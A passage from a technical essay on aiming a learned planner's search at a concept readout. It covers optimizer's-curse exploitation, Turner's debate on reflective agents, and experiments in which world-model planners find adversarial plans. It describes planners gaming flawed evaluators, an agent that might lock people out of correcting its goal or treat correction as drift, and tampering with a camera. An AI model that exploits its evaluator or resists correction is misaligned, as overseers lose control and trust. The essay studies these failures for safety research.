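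Next, the engineers need cases where the camera image doesn't match the room. For example, a diamond could have rolled behind the stand, out of view, or a photograph over the lens could show a diamond that isn't there. If the score is high for the hidden diamond and low for the photograph, the search is aimed at what is in the room. If the score depends on the image instead, the engineers can look for another variable that separates the two cases and connect the search to it. They may not find one. For example, a network that sees one camera image at a time and has no memory couldn't represent a diamond behind the stand, so no edit could aim its search at what is in the room.

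The engineers should also compare two plans that lead to the same room but differ in whether people can refit the readout afterwards. If the plan that locks people out scores higher, that would be a sign that the planner protects its current goal. The plans must be long enough for a later change of goal to affect the outcome, because the incentive comes from choices the robot would make after the change. Each time the network learns more, the engineers should run the old encoder and readout alongside the new ones on the same recorded situations, including the hidden diamond and the photograph. If the results disagree, either the readout no longer tracks the same thing or the new version corrects an old mistake, and someone would have to look at the room to find out which.

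The liemond would pass all of these tests. It is in the room and in view, the old and new readouts may both score it highly, and the score doesn't depend on any change to the readout's file. As with any classification error, someone would discover the mistake only by examining the object itself.

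## Whether a planner that knows its concepts are fallible would avoid exploiting them

Engineers would have less to check if the planner did some of the checking itself. A robot that knew its diamond readout fails on some plans could search in a way that seldom reached those plans. Turner, who objects to building agents that aim at evaluations of diamonds, argues that an agent that values diamonds would search this way without being told to. If he is right, a readout could have many flaws and still be a safe target, as long as the agent knew itself well enough to avoid them.

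### Why an agent would avoid fooling itself

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), Turner imagines a diamond-seeking agent that could either improve its method for making diamonds or look into simulating hostile superintelligent minds. One of those minds might persuade the agent that the simulation will produce enormous numbers of diamonds, and the agent would then score that plan very high. But the agent can predict beforehand that looking into the simulation would leave it deceived and with few diamonds. It chooses the option that it expects to produce more diamonds, so it works on its method.

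In this argument, choosing what to think about is a decision like any other. An agent is *reflective* in Turner's sense if it can predict the results of its own thinking and act on the prediction. He gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays in one holiday home. If the man knows this, he can avoid the house and stay kind elsewhere without having to fix how he behaves there.

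Turner concludes that an agent's values needn't be right in every situation, whereas a grader has to give sensible scores to every plan an actor could find. He accepts that the agent will sometimes pick a bad plan because it overrated the plan. But the agent isn't trying to make such mistakes, so he expects them to be uncommon and mostly small.

### Asking what a method of search would produce

Choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans is called *argmax*. One commenter on Turner's argument illustrated the problem with argmax by writing an imaginary stack trace, the list a computer prints when a program stops unexpectedly, showing which function called which. The agent's main program calls a function named "deliberate", which lists every plan and passes the list to another function. That function grades the plans one at a time, including any that would fool the grader. The trace ends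 because someone halted the program from the keyboard while it was predicting a plan's consequences.

The commenter argues that this agent predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated plans by method Y. If it did, it would conclude that listing all plans and picking the highest-rated one returns a plan that exploits its grader's errors and probably achieves little, so it would drop the method.

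The question has an exact answer in a simple case like the earlier one, where one plan in 10,000 was worthless but scored 1. Let q be the share of such plans, and suppose that the worth of the others ranges evenly from 0 to 0.9. The planner meets no bad plan among N random ones with probability (1 − q)^N, and the best of N sound plans is worth 0.9 × N/(N + 1) on average. Comparing N plans and taking the top one is therefore worth

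0.9 × N/(N + 1) × (1 − q)^N

If one plan in 10,000 is bad, this comes to 0.82 for 10 plans, 0.88 for 100, 0.81 for 1,000 and 0.33 for 10,000. A planner that did the calculation would stop at about 100 plans, or in general at about 1/√q, where q is the fraction of plans that are bad.

Turner also thinks argmax wastes effort. An agent that considers every plan has to make its judgment robust to every plan that could fool it, so it spends computing power both on finding such plans and on defending against them. It would do better to leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

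### Searching a little

Turner says people already plan like this. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and that his choice depends mostly on the habits that bring those three to mind. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked whether this isn't still argmax over the plans that remain. Turner thought that calling it argmax hides what matters, which is where the plans come from.

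Another participant compared two ways of finding a picture of a face. Searching all possible images for the one that a face classifier scores highest would probably produce an image that exploits the classifier. The alternative is to draw 10,000 images from a program trained to generate realistic faces and keep the five best, which the participant was willing to bet would really be faces. The critic in that exchange agreed, but replied that picking one image out of 10,000 is a fairly weak search. The method is safe only while finding a deceptive image takes a stronger search.

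Another commenter worked out how drawing plans from habit relates to maximizing a score. Let p(x) be the chance that plan x comes to mind by habit, and S(x) its score. Suppose the agent shifts these chances toward high scores, but with a penalty for moving away from habit. If the penalty is T times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best compromise gives each plan a chance proportional to p(x) × exp(S(x)/T).

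Now suppose that ordinary plans all score 0.9, and that a plan which fools the readout scores 1 but comes up only once in a million times. If T is 0.1, the agent picks the fooling plan about three times in a million. If T is 0.005, it does so 99.8% of the time. Habit protects the agent as long as the score isn't weighted too heavily against it. But the agent also passes over good plans that would rarely have come up, and those are much of the reason for building a capable planner. A commenter made the same complaint about quantilization, a proposal in which an agent picks at random from the best few percent of the plans that some trusted source would suggest. Quantilization lets its designer trade capability for safety, but somebody still has to supply the trusted source.

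Turner sketched a program for the kind of agent he has in mind. It starts from a plan to do nothing, generates five changes to the current plan, and accepts a change if the agent predicts it will lead to more diamonds. Shah objected that this is a search for plans that score high on the agent's diamond judgment, much like the designs Turner rejects. In both, some part of the system has to detect plans that the evaluating part would wrongly score high, so the difference is how well the system detects them.

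Turner answered that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman come up with different plans as well as grading them differently, because each has spent years learning to make plans of a certain kind. An agent that had been rewarded for diamonds would think of plans about diamonds, while one that had been rewarded for high grades would think of studying the grader. Shah accepted this, but pointed out that the safety then comes from the agent's training history and not from the structure Turner had been defending.

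A retargeted network learned to plan while pursuing a different goal, so at first it would have no habit of exploiting the diamond readout. If it then went on learning from the readout's scores, it would learn to do whatever raised them. A participant in a related discussion described a system whose evaluator slightly overvalues blue diamonds. Training would make the part that proposes actions favour blue diamonds too. If the system then found a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting diamonds. The opposing view was that it would not, because painting had never earned it anything. That seems right for a system that only repeats what has worked, but less convincing for one that reasons about new situations.

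### Scams, ideologies and larger searches

Wei Dai's main objection was that people fool themselves. They fall for scams and join cults, even though they consider few plans and would rather not be deceived. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else is trying to deceive the victim. Dai thought many strange religions and ideologies come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas and raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. But he maintained that an agent that searches all plans, or aims at a grader's output, would be far worse off.

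Dai's next argument is harder to answer. An AI that matched the achievements of a whole society would presumably have to do about as much searching as the society does, and human societies already produce harmful ideologies regularly with that much searching. A more capable system would search further, into ideas unlike any it had learned from, where dangerous ones might be more common. In the simple case above, limiting the search in each decision doesn't remove this problem. A planner that stops at 100 plans every time comes across a bad plan in about 1% of its decisions, so it would fail about ten times on average over 1,000 decisions.

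Competition may also push toward larger searches. Dai argued that an AI that avoids argmax would lose to an otherwise equal rival that uses it. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that estimates about the distant future are so uncertain that maximizing them mostly selects noise. He expected useful systems to use a softer rule, choosing each option with a probability that rises with its score. Dai answered that when one option scores far above the rest, the softer rule picks it nearly every time. The formula with T supports him, since the effect depends on the size of the score gap relative to T.

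Another of Turner's critics expects capable agents to turn their habits into explicit goals, because a habit may not be triggered when it is relevant. Someone who dislikes spiders may never think of them when he bets that he can sleep in a haunted house, so the dislike doesn't affect his decision. If he has worked out that he wants to avoid spiders, he can check every plan against that goal, including plans unlike anything he has done. The critic expects agents to eventually merge their goals into one quantity to maximize, at which point Goodhart effects return. The reply was that people who adopt an explicit moral theory mostly go on deciding by the same habits as before. This dispute doesn't apply to retargeting, because engineers give the search an explicit goal at the start.

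*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, considers a related case, in which one AI model helps to train or inspect another. It predicts that the main system will exploit the helper more often if it has an incentive to do so, and less often if its goal has little to do with the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on how much computing power the main system can put into finding an exploit. A retargeted planner has an incentive to exploit the readout because the readout's output is its goal, and a large search budget makes it more likely to find an exploit.

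### Errors that the agent can recognize

A planner that knows its concepts are fallible can avoid only what it would consider a mistake, so how much its caution helps depends on which of the three failures it faces.

Caution helps most with forecast errors. A failed flick would be a bad outcome by the robot's own standard, so the robot has a reason to choose the slow plan or to practise with a pebble first.

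Knowing that its concepts are fallible would only partly help an agent avoid tampering. Turner's simulated minds are a kind of tampering in which a plan corrupts the agent's judgment while the agent is still considering it. An agent could learn to recognize such lines of thought and abandon them early. It would also refuse to tape a photograph over its lens, but only if its world model tracks both the room and the camera image. Caution can also lead an agent to resist correction. Turner expects his agent to prevent its values from drifting, and a robot with a faulty readout might treat the engineers' correction as drift.

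Caution doesn't help with classification errors, because nothing is wrong by the agent's own standards. Byrnes made this objection in the comments on *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. In his example, a programmer and an AI both want diamonds, but they understand "diamond" differently. Where their concepts differ, the programmer thinks the AI has found a loophole, while the AI thinks it has found "an awesome out-of-the-box way to make lots of diamonds". Byrnes thinks the conflict seems to vanish in Turner's account only because Turner leaves out the programmer. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing, but this objection doesn't depend on the wording.

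A participant in the related discussion gave the example of someone who cares about saving lives and might decide to have people's heads frozen so that their minds can later live in a pleasant computer simulation. This person has no past experience with simulated people, and the plan is absurd from the standpoint of evolution, since nobody in the simulation has genes. Yet the person could think it over carefully and still conclude that it saves lives. More reflection would help only if it changed their idea of what a life is.

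Turner answers the general worry by pointing out that two agents can want different things without one exploiting the other's standards. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks on which their tastes differ. This is why some classification errors would do little harm. If a robot counted laboratory-grown stones as diamonds, for example, that would probably matter only to jewellers. The liemond is worse, because a robot would end up making it just by pursuing its own goal well.

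Another commenter thought that the trouble with a value such as caring about humans is more "genuine vagueness where precision matters" than trick inputs. Without searching for flaws in its concepts, an AI might learn that it should keep people alive but comatose, settle for preserving a record of their history, or have firm views on whether uploading a mind kills the person.

Vivek Hebbar, whom Turner quotes, proposed an agent that could doubt its own concept. The agent aims to satisfy an ideal standard, which its internal evaluator only tries to approximate. When the agent considers searching widely and taking the top plan, the evaluator accounts for the fact that some plans must score high with it and low by the ideal, so it rates the search poorly. Turner doesn't think people have such an ideal standard behind their many particular motives. But the proposal identifies what a retargeted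 planner lacks, which is a standard beyond its own concept. If the planner's goal is simply a high readout, then a high reading for foil and glass is a success, whereas if the readout were only evidence of what the engineers meant by "diamond", the planner would have a reason to ask them. That would change the target from diamonds to the engineers' meaning, which is a harder concept to find in the network.

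### What the agent would have to know about its own errors

Even with forecast errors, the agent needs a good estimate of how often it is wrong. Suppose, as before, that one plan in 10,000 is bad, and that the planner repeats the earlier calculation with its own estimate of that rate.

| Planner's estimate of the share of bad plans | Plans it compares | Worth it expects | Worth it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
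| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The overconfident planners also reflect on what their method of search will produce, but they get the wrong answer. If the agent counts none of the bad plans as bad, as with liemonds, it estimates q as zero and its calculation never favors stopping.

The robot might instead estimate its uncertainty about each plan and discard the doubtful ones. Suppose its forecast is badly wrong on 1,000 plans out of 100,000, and it correctly doubts 990 of those 1,000. The ten bad plans that remain are ones it is confidently wrong about. The share of bad plans has fallen from one in 100 to about one in 10,000, which raises the sensible number of plans to compare from about ten to about 100. But a planner that compared all the remaining plans would still pick one of the ten if they scored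 above the sound ones.

Turner quotes a version of this objection from Arbital that addresses Smith and Winkler's remedy of shrinking noisy estimates. The remedy assumes that the agent's starting beliefs and noise estimates are correct. If either contains a large flaw, a wide search is likely to find it. Turner agrees that nobody can avoid the optimizer's curse completely, and relies on the agent to keep its search away from the worst cases.

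So the agent's uncertainty has to be accurate for the plans its search selects, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy on average. In some experiments with learned world models, the model's own scores didn't separate plans that worked from plans that failed. The robot could try to measure the problem by recording how often its chosen plans fall short of their scores. If one plan in 10,000 were bad and each search covered 1,000 plans, about 19 out of 200 chosen plans would fail, and the robot could use that to estimate the true rate of bad plans. The record would apply only to searches of the same kind, because a new tool or a larger budget could change the failure rate. It would also miss every liemond, since liemonds don't fall short of their scores.

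## Experiments in which planners search inside learned world models

The arguments so far rely on an imagined robot and simple calculations. Researchers have also built systems that work much like that robot, with a planner that searches for actions inside a learned world model. These systems are the nearest existing test of retargeting, because the planner's score depends on latent states that a network uses for prediction. Most run in simulators, where researchers can carry out any plan from the same starting point and see whether it works.

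### Monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent tries to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. From these, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Inside the learned copy of the game that these networks formed, an evolutionary search adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to make the agent survive as long as possible.

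In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the learned game from firing a single fireball. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. These moves don't work in the real game. The controller's inputs included the internal memory of the network that simulated the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They explain that such an agent usually fails in the real game because it reaches states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong.

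They made the flaws harder to exploit by adding randomness. The second network gives probabilities for the next state, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the learned game draws from them. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and tested each one in 100 runs of the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned game | Average steps survived in the real game |
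|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A controller making random moves survives for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived far longer than the 750 steps that count as solving the level. Scores in the learned game would not have helped in choosing the temperature, since the controller that did worst in the real game had the highest score in the learned one.

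The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game don't fire whatever the agent does, because sampling never produces the outcomes in which a fireball forms. A controller trained there therefore doesn't learn to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of a search finding a flaw.

Both are forecast errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. It lists this one among agents that exploit a flawed environment, separately from those that exploit a badly chosen reward. Staying alive was the right goal, but the learned game mispredicted what would kill the agent.

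### A picture as the goal

Ha and Schmidhuber's search took place during training and produced a fixed controller. More recent systems search for a new plan each time they face a problem, as the diamond robot does. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images fixed and trains only a predictor, which forecasts the next latent state from the recent ones and an action. One of its tasks, Wall, is a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. Its training data were 1,920 recordings of an agent moving at random.

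A person sets the goal by supplying a picture of the desired scene, which the encoder turns into a target latent state, z_g. The planner minimizes the squared distance between the predicted final state and the target, ‖ẑ − z_g‖². In the notation used for the robot, the readout c is minus this squared distance, so a state scores highly if its latent numbers are close to those of the goal picture.

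The planner looks for a cheap plan with the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM, which goes back to Reuven Rubinstein in 1999. With the settings in the experiments below, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to those 30. Its mean is the current plan.
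5. Repeat from step 1 with the new distribution, for 30 rounds in all.

The search therefore scores 9,000 sequences. Only the latent distance decides their ranking, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out. Unlike picking the best of N random plans, CEM draws each round's candidates near the ones that scored well before. The search can therefore move into a whole region of plans that the model overrates, even if random draws would rarely land there. In ordinary use, the agent carries out only the first part of the final plan, takes a new image and searches again, which is called replanning.

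A retargeted network would differ from these systems in its goal, its search and its size. In DINO-WM, the goal is one point in latent space, described by about 75,000 numbers, and a state has to match all of them to get the best score. A readout for "the diamond is in the room" would accept many different scenes, giving a planner more room to find a liemond. These experiments therefore probably understate classification errors. They also can't show tampering, because the simulated agents can't reach a camera or their own files. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) comes a little closer to a goal in words by adding a small network that turns a sentence such as "The red object is at the green zone" into a target latent state, but the planner still searches for that one state.

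CEM is a hand-written search algorithm attached to the network, so the experiments don't test search that the network learned. They also don't test Turner's idea that an agent that knows its own weaknesses would avoid them, because CEM only minimizes an objective function. The models are small, and DINO-WM's predictor has about 19 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

### A longer search and a worse plan

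An image optimized until a classifier is 99% sure it shows a tabby cat may look like a mosaic of coloured blocks. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) asked whether planners exploit world models in the same way. They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out.

In their test, the planner runs as usual, but after each round of the search the researchers also carry out the current plan in the simulator, from the original starting point. The planner doesn't receive the results. Of the problems that the plan solved after at least one round, the *adversarial rate* is the share that the final plan fails.

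The first experiments used DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall and LeWM on 200 problems each in Cube and TwoRoom. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. TwoRoom, like Wall, has two rooms and a door. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the models predict one latent state per block.

On Wall, the plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues also computed the true cost, which is the same distance measured from the frame that the simulator actually reached, and found that it fell at first and then rose. In the notation for the robot, the predicted cost uses ẑ and the true cost uses z, so the gap between them is forecast error measured through the readout. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*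 (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) had already shown a case in which the true result worsened as the search went on while the predicted result stayed good, with a model that worked from physical states instead of images.

The longer search did much less harm on the other two tasks, with success falling from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues then ran the test on more tasks, on a third model, JEPA-WM, and on MPPI, another planner that samples many action sequences. In PushT, the agent must push a T-shaped block into position. PointMaze has a ball in a maze, and Reacher has an arm with two joints.

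| Task | Planner and world model | Problems the final plan lost, out of those solved after some round | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI on DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM on DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM on LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI on JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI on LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM on LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
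| Wall | CEM on JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| PushT | CEM on LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM on LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI on LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM on JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM on DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM on DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include all three models and both planners, so no single model or planner explains the large losses.

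The adversarial rate probably overstates the harm when the rate is small. Over 30 rounds, a plan that ends near the edge of the goal area can drift in and out of it, and the problem counts as lost if the plan happens to be outside at the end. This could account for most of the rates below 8%, and for part of the 16% on Cube, where overall success fell by only four points. Drift in both directions would leave overall success unchanged, so it would not explain the 17-point fall on Wall.

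On Wall, Tian and colleagues also carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, when one plan had a lower predicted cost than another, its true cost was lower by 85% of that gap on average. At round 20, it was lower by only 44% of the gap. By then the search was selecting mostly for forecast errors, as in the optimizer's curse.

### Can the model tell which plans will fail?

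The previous section left open whether a planner could recognize its own bad plans. Tian and colleagues took the problems solved in some earlier round and tested whether various scores could separate later plans that failed from those that still worked. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

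The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest state in the training data scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other measures of unfamiliarity reached 0.56 and 0.63. These measures are meant to detect unusual predictions, but the failing plans had ordinary ones. On Wall, the predicted end state of every failing plan except one was as close to the training data as a real frame is. A robot that rejected plans with odd predicted outcomes would therefore keep plans like these.

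The actions were slightly more informative. On Wall, many failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and scores based on the actions reached 0.61 and 0.63. Limiting actions to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. The rate on Cube stayed at 16%, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

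Uncertainty estimates were more useful during the search than as a test afterwards. When Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors for Wall and penalized plans on which the five predictors disagreed, success rose from 39% to 61%. So a planner that accounts for its own uncertainty can avoid some of its bad plans.

### Wrong positions in the training data

Each moment in the Wall recordings includes an image and the agent's stored position. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The model therefore predicted only half the actual change in position for each action, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

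Tian and colleagues continued the model's training with corrected positions and repeated the test. On a set of 50 problems, the success rate was 84% with corrected positions and 42% after the same amount of training with the original ones, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

| Planner on Wall (CEM, 30 rounds) | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.39 | 52% |
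| Released model, actions limited to the training range | 0.52 | 37% |
| Released model with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 10% |
| Positions corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Positions corrected from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

The worst CEM result came from a particular mistake in the data. With correct data, the same planner could search for 30 rounds and lose almost nothing, which supports the view that prediction keeps concepts accurate. The result also supports the other side of the debate, because a model trained to predict its data learns the data's mistakes. The usual check on held-out data didn't reveal this mistake, and the planner built its plans around it. Wentworth worries about the same kind of error in human raters, whose mistakes are regular and predictable. Such errors would be much harder to find in a concept such as "what the user intends" than in a position in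 a room.

Better average prediction does not guarantee a safer search either. When Tian and colleagues updated some of the statistics that LeWM uses to scale its internal numbers on TwoRoom, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but such a large drop in error should have lowered the rate if the two were closely linked.

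### Checking a plan against its own forecast

The round-trip check in the table repairs the planner without correcting the data. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of consecutive latent states from the recordings to estimate the sum of the five actions between them. During the search, the planner applies this network to the predicted states and compares the estimate with the sum of the plan's actions. If a plan calls for five large steps but the predicted states look like the result of small ones, the mismatch adds to the plan's cost.

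The network estimates only the sum of the actions in a block because many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom it recovered the sums almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

The check raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. For MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM, the rate rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It brought no significant gain on the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and for JEPA-WM on PushT the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

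Unlike the withheld test that was supposed to catch loopholes, this check is part of the cost, so the planner searches for plans that pass it. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% when the search went from 30 rounds to 60, so a longer search also weakened the repair. On Cube, success rose from 79% to 82%. The check also compares a plan only with the model's forecast of that plan. The plan to build a liemond would pass, since the robot correctly predicts what its actions will produce.

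Replanning also repairs some of the damage. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, against 89% with the check. On Cube, CEM solved 70% with replanning, against 81% with the check. Most benchmarks report only success with replanning, so they can hide how often a single search goes wrong. Replanning also can't help when the first mistake is irreversible, as when the diamond has gone out of the window. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to retrain the model on the trajectories that the planner produces.

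### When a larger search helps

Zhang and Li (2026) found in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that more search usually improved plans. They compared a small search of 320 candidates with the standard search of 9,000. Using a single plan per problem, JEPA-WM solved 12.5% of PushT problems with the small search and 67.4% with the standard one. On Wall, its success rate rose from 27% to 74%.

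These results mostly agree with those of Tian and colleagues, whose success rate on Wall also rose for the first 11 rounds. They found that JEPA-WM with CEM solved 71% of Wall problems after 30 rounds, close to Zhang and Li's 74%. The two studies disagree on DINO-WM's success rate on Wall, at 39% and 65%. Zhang and Li used a different trained copy of DINO-WM, which the developers of JEPA-WM had produced for comparison, so the steep decline may be specific to one trained model rather than caused by the method.

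Zhang and Li also examined how well the cost distinguishes among the candidates in the last round. With the small search on PointMaze, at least one of these candidates reached the goal in 90% of the problems, but the lowest-cost one did so in only 56%. With the standard search, the lowest-cost candidate did no better than a random one from the same round. The same cost had already selected these candidates over many rounds, so it could do little more to distinguish them.

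In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how to tell whether a planner failed because it searched too little. They used tasks with a solution known from a demonstration and computed that solution's cost under the planner's own cost function. If the known solution has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the cost function scored a worse plan as better. On a development set from PushT, DINO-WM's planner failed 20 tasks, and in 17 of them the search had missed a lower-cost known solution.

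Results were the opposite on Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. DINO-WM's planner failed 67 of 112 tasks, and in every failure some candidate had a cost at least as low as the known solution's. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from the frames that the arm really reached, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When they computed it from the predicted states, the AUROC was 0.54. The readout was therefore sound, and the errors came from the forecasts. Making the search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but DINO-WM solved 43 tasks instead of 45. JEPA-WM solved 34 instead of 27, a gain that could be due to chance.

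On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 demonstrations whose start and end were most like the task's and executed the average without using a model. This solved 127 tasks. Using the world model to choose one of the same 30 demonstrations solved at most 87. Much of the difference came from placing the hand, and the averaging method required the hand's final position, so it is specific to robot arms. Still, choosing with the model hurt performance even when every option was something a demonstrator had done.

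They also showed that forecast quality can change how the planner fails. They kept the PushT tasks and the planner the same but stored DINO-WM's predictor with fewer and fewer bits per number, which makes its forecasts worse. At full precision, 22% of the failures happened because a worse plan had a lower cost than a better one. That share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

Their mathematics helps explain why a modest error can be harmless. Suppose the forecast errors are independent of the true costs and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of N, its true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. The limit is 6.8σ for 320 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000, so a much larger search adds little risk if σ is small. The result assumes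 that the planner fixes its candidates in advance, but CEM draws new candidates near those it rated highly, including those it overrated. This is one reason the decline on Wall can be steeper than the formula suggests.

Jia and colleagues also tested V-JEPA-2-AC, a billion-parameter model trained on recordings of real robots, in a simulated kitchen. Every failure they labelled came from the cost function ranking a worse plan above a better one. The AUROC was 0.97 for real outcomes and 0.38 for predicted ones. So a bigger model trained on real data still had this problem. But the test was weak, because most of the tasks required only a small hand movement, and a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90.

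### Correct forecasts and a misleading distance

The failures on Wall and Metaworld were mostly forecast errors. Researchers can look for classification errors by replacing the learned predictor with the simulator, which makes every forecast exact.

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) tested planning in several tiny worlds drawn as images of 32 by 32 pixels. In one, an agent pushes a cup along a table. A light push slides the cup, while a hard push moves it further but usually tips it over, after which no action has any effect. Hu gave the planner goals up to forty steps away and compared several ways of training the encoder. Exact forecasts barely changed the results. With them, the planner still failed 54% of the time using LeWM's encoder and 46% using an encoder trained with another common method.

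The encoders had placed images of tipped cups among images of upright ones, so a tipped cup near the right spot counted as close to the goal, just as a liemond counts as a diamond. Hu then trained an encoder so that the distance between two states reflects how often one leads to the other. No tipped cup becomes upright again in the recordings, so the new encoder placed tipped cups far from the goal, and the planner almost never failed. This is a small study by one author, and in another of its worlds the new method still failed a third of the time.

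The cup also tests the argument that prediction keeps concepts accurate. A tipped cup stops responding to pushes, so training a network to predict the next state strongly favors representing whether the cup is tipped. The network may well have represented this, since planners using the same encoders reached goals three steps away at least 96% of the time. But a distance between two states adds up all their differences, and it can give too little weight to a decisive one. Similarly, a network could contain a good diamond variable while the readout that engineers connected to its search responded mostly to something else.

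Zhang and Li found that whether errors come mainly from the forecasts or from the cost function depends on the task. They scored how well the cost function chose among JEPA-WM's last-round candidates, where 0 means it always picked the best and 1 means it did no better than chance. On PointMaze it scored 0.61 with predicted states and 0.06 with the states the candidates actually reached, so nearly all the error came from the forecasts. On PushT the scores were 0.58 and 0.53, so perfect forecasts would hardly have helped.

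Exact forecasts can also fail to help because the search misses good plans. *IMWM* (2026) describes a planner that barely improved when the simulator replaced its learned predictor, with the cost function and search budget unchanged. The remaining failures came from the search.

More accurate forecasts can even make a planner worse. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), a planner with exact forecasts failed 16 problems in TwoRoom, but it solved 11 of them when it used the learned predictor instead. One possible explanation is that the true latent distance favoured stopping partway to the goal, and the learned predictor's errors offset this by making it look better to keep going.

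## Whether feedback from visited states corrects the planner's concepts

Most of the planners in those experiments searched models that had finished learning. When Tian and colleagues carried out a bad plan, they recorded the failure but did not train the model on it. A robot that kept learning while it acted could learn from such failures. After each search, it would go to the state that scored highest under its concepts, and if a bad forecast had produced that score, the next camera image would reveal the mistake. The planner would therefore gather data where the model's errors attract it, and on this view exploitation is temporary because the model learns from those data.

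### Training on the planner's own states

Ross and Bagnell (2012) turned this idea into a theorem in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They started from a common problem in control engineering. Engineers fit a model to recordings of a system, then compute the best *policy* for that model, which is a rule that picks an action in every state. The policy then does badly, even though the model's error on the recordings was small, because it leads the system to states that the recordings seldom covered.

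Their remedy extends DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, a 2011 algorithm that teaches a program to imitate an expert. It needs an *exploration distribution*, a source of useful situations and actions such as a skilled pilot's flights, and it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the policy that looks best under the current model.
2. Collect new data, half by running that policy in the real system and half from the exploration distribution.
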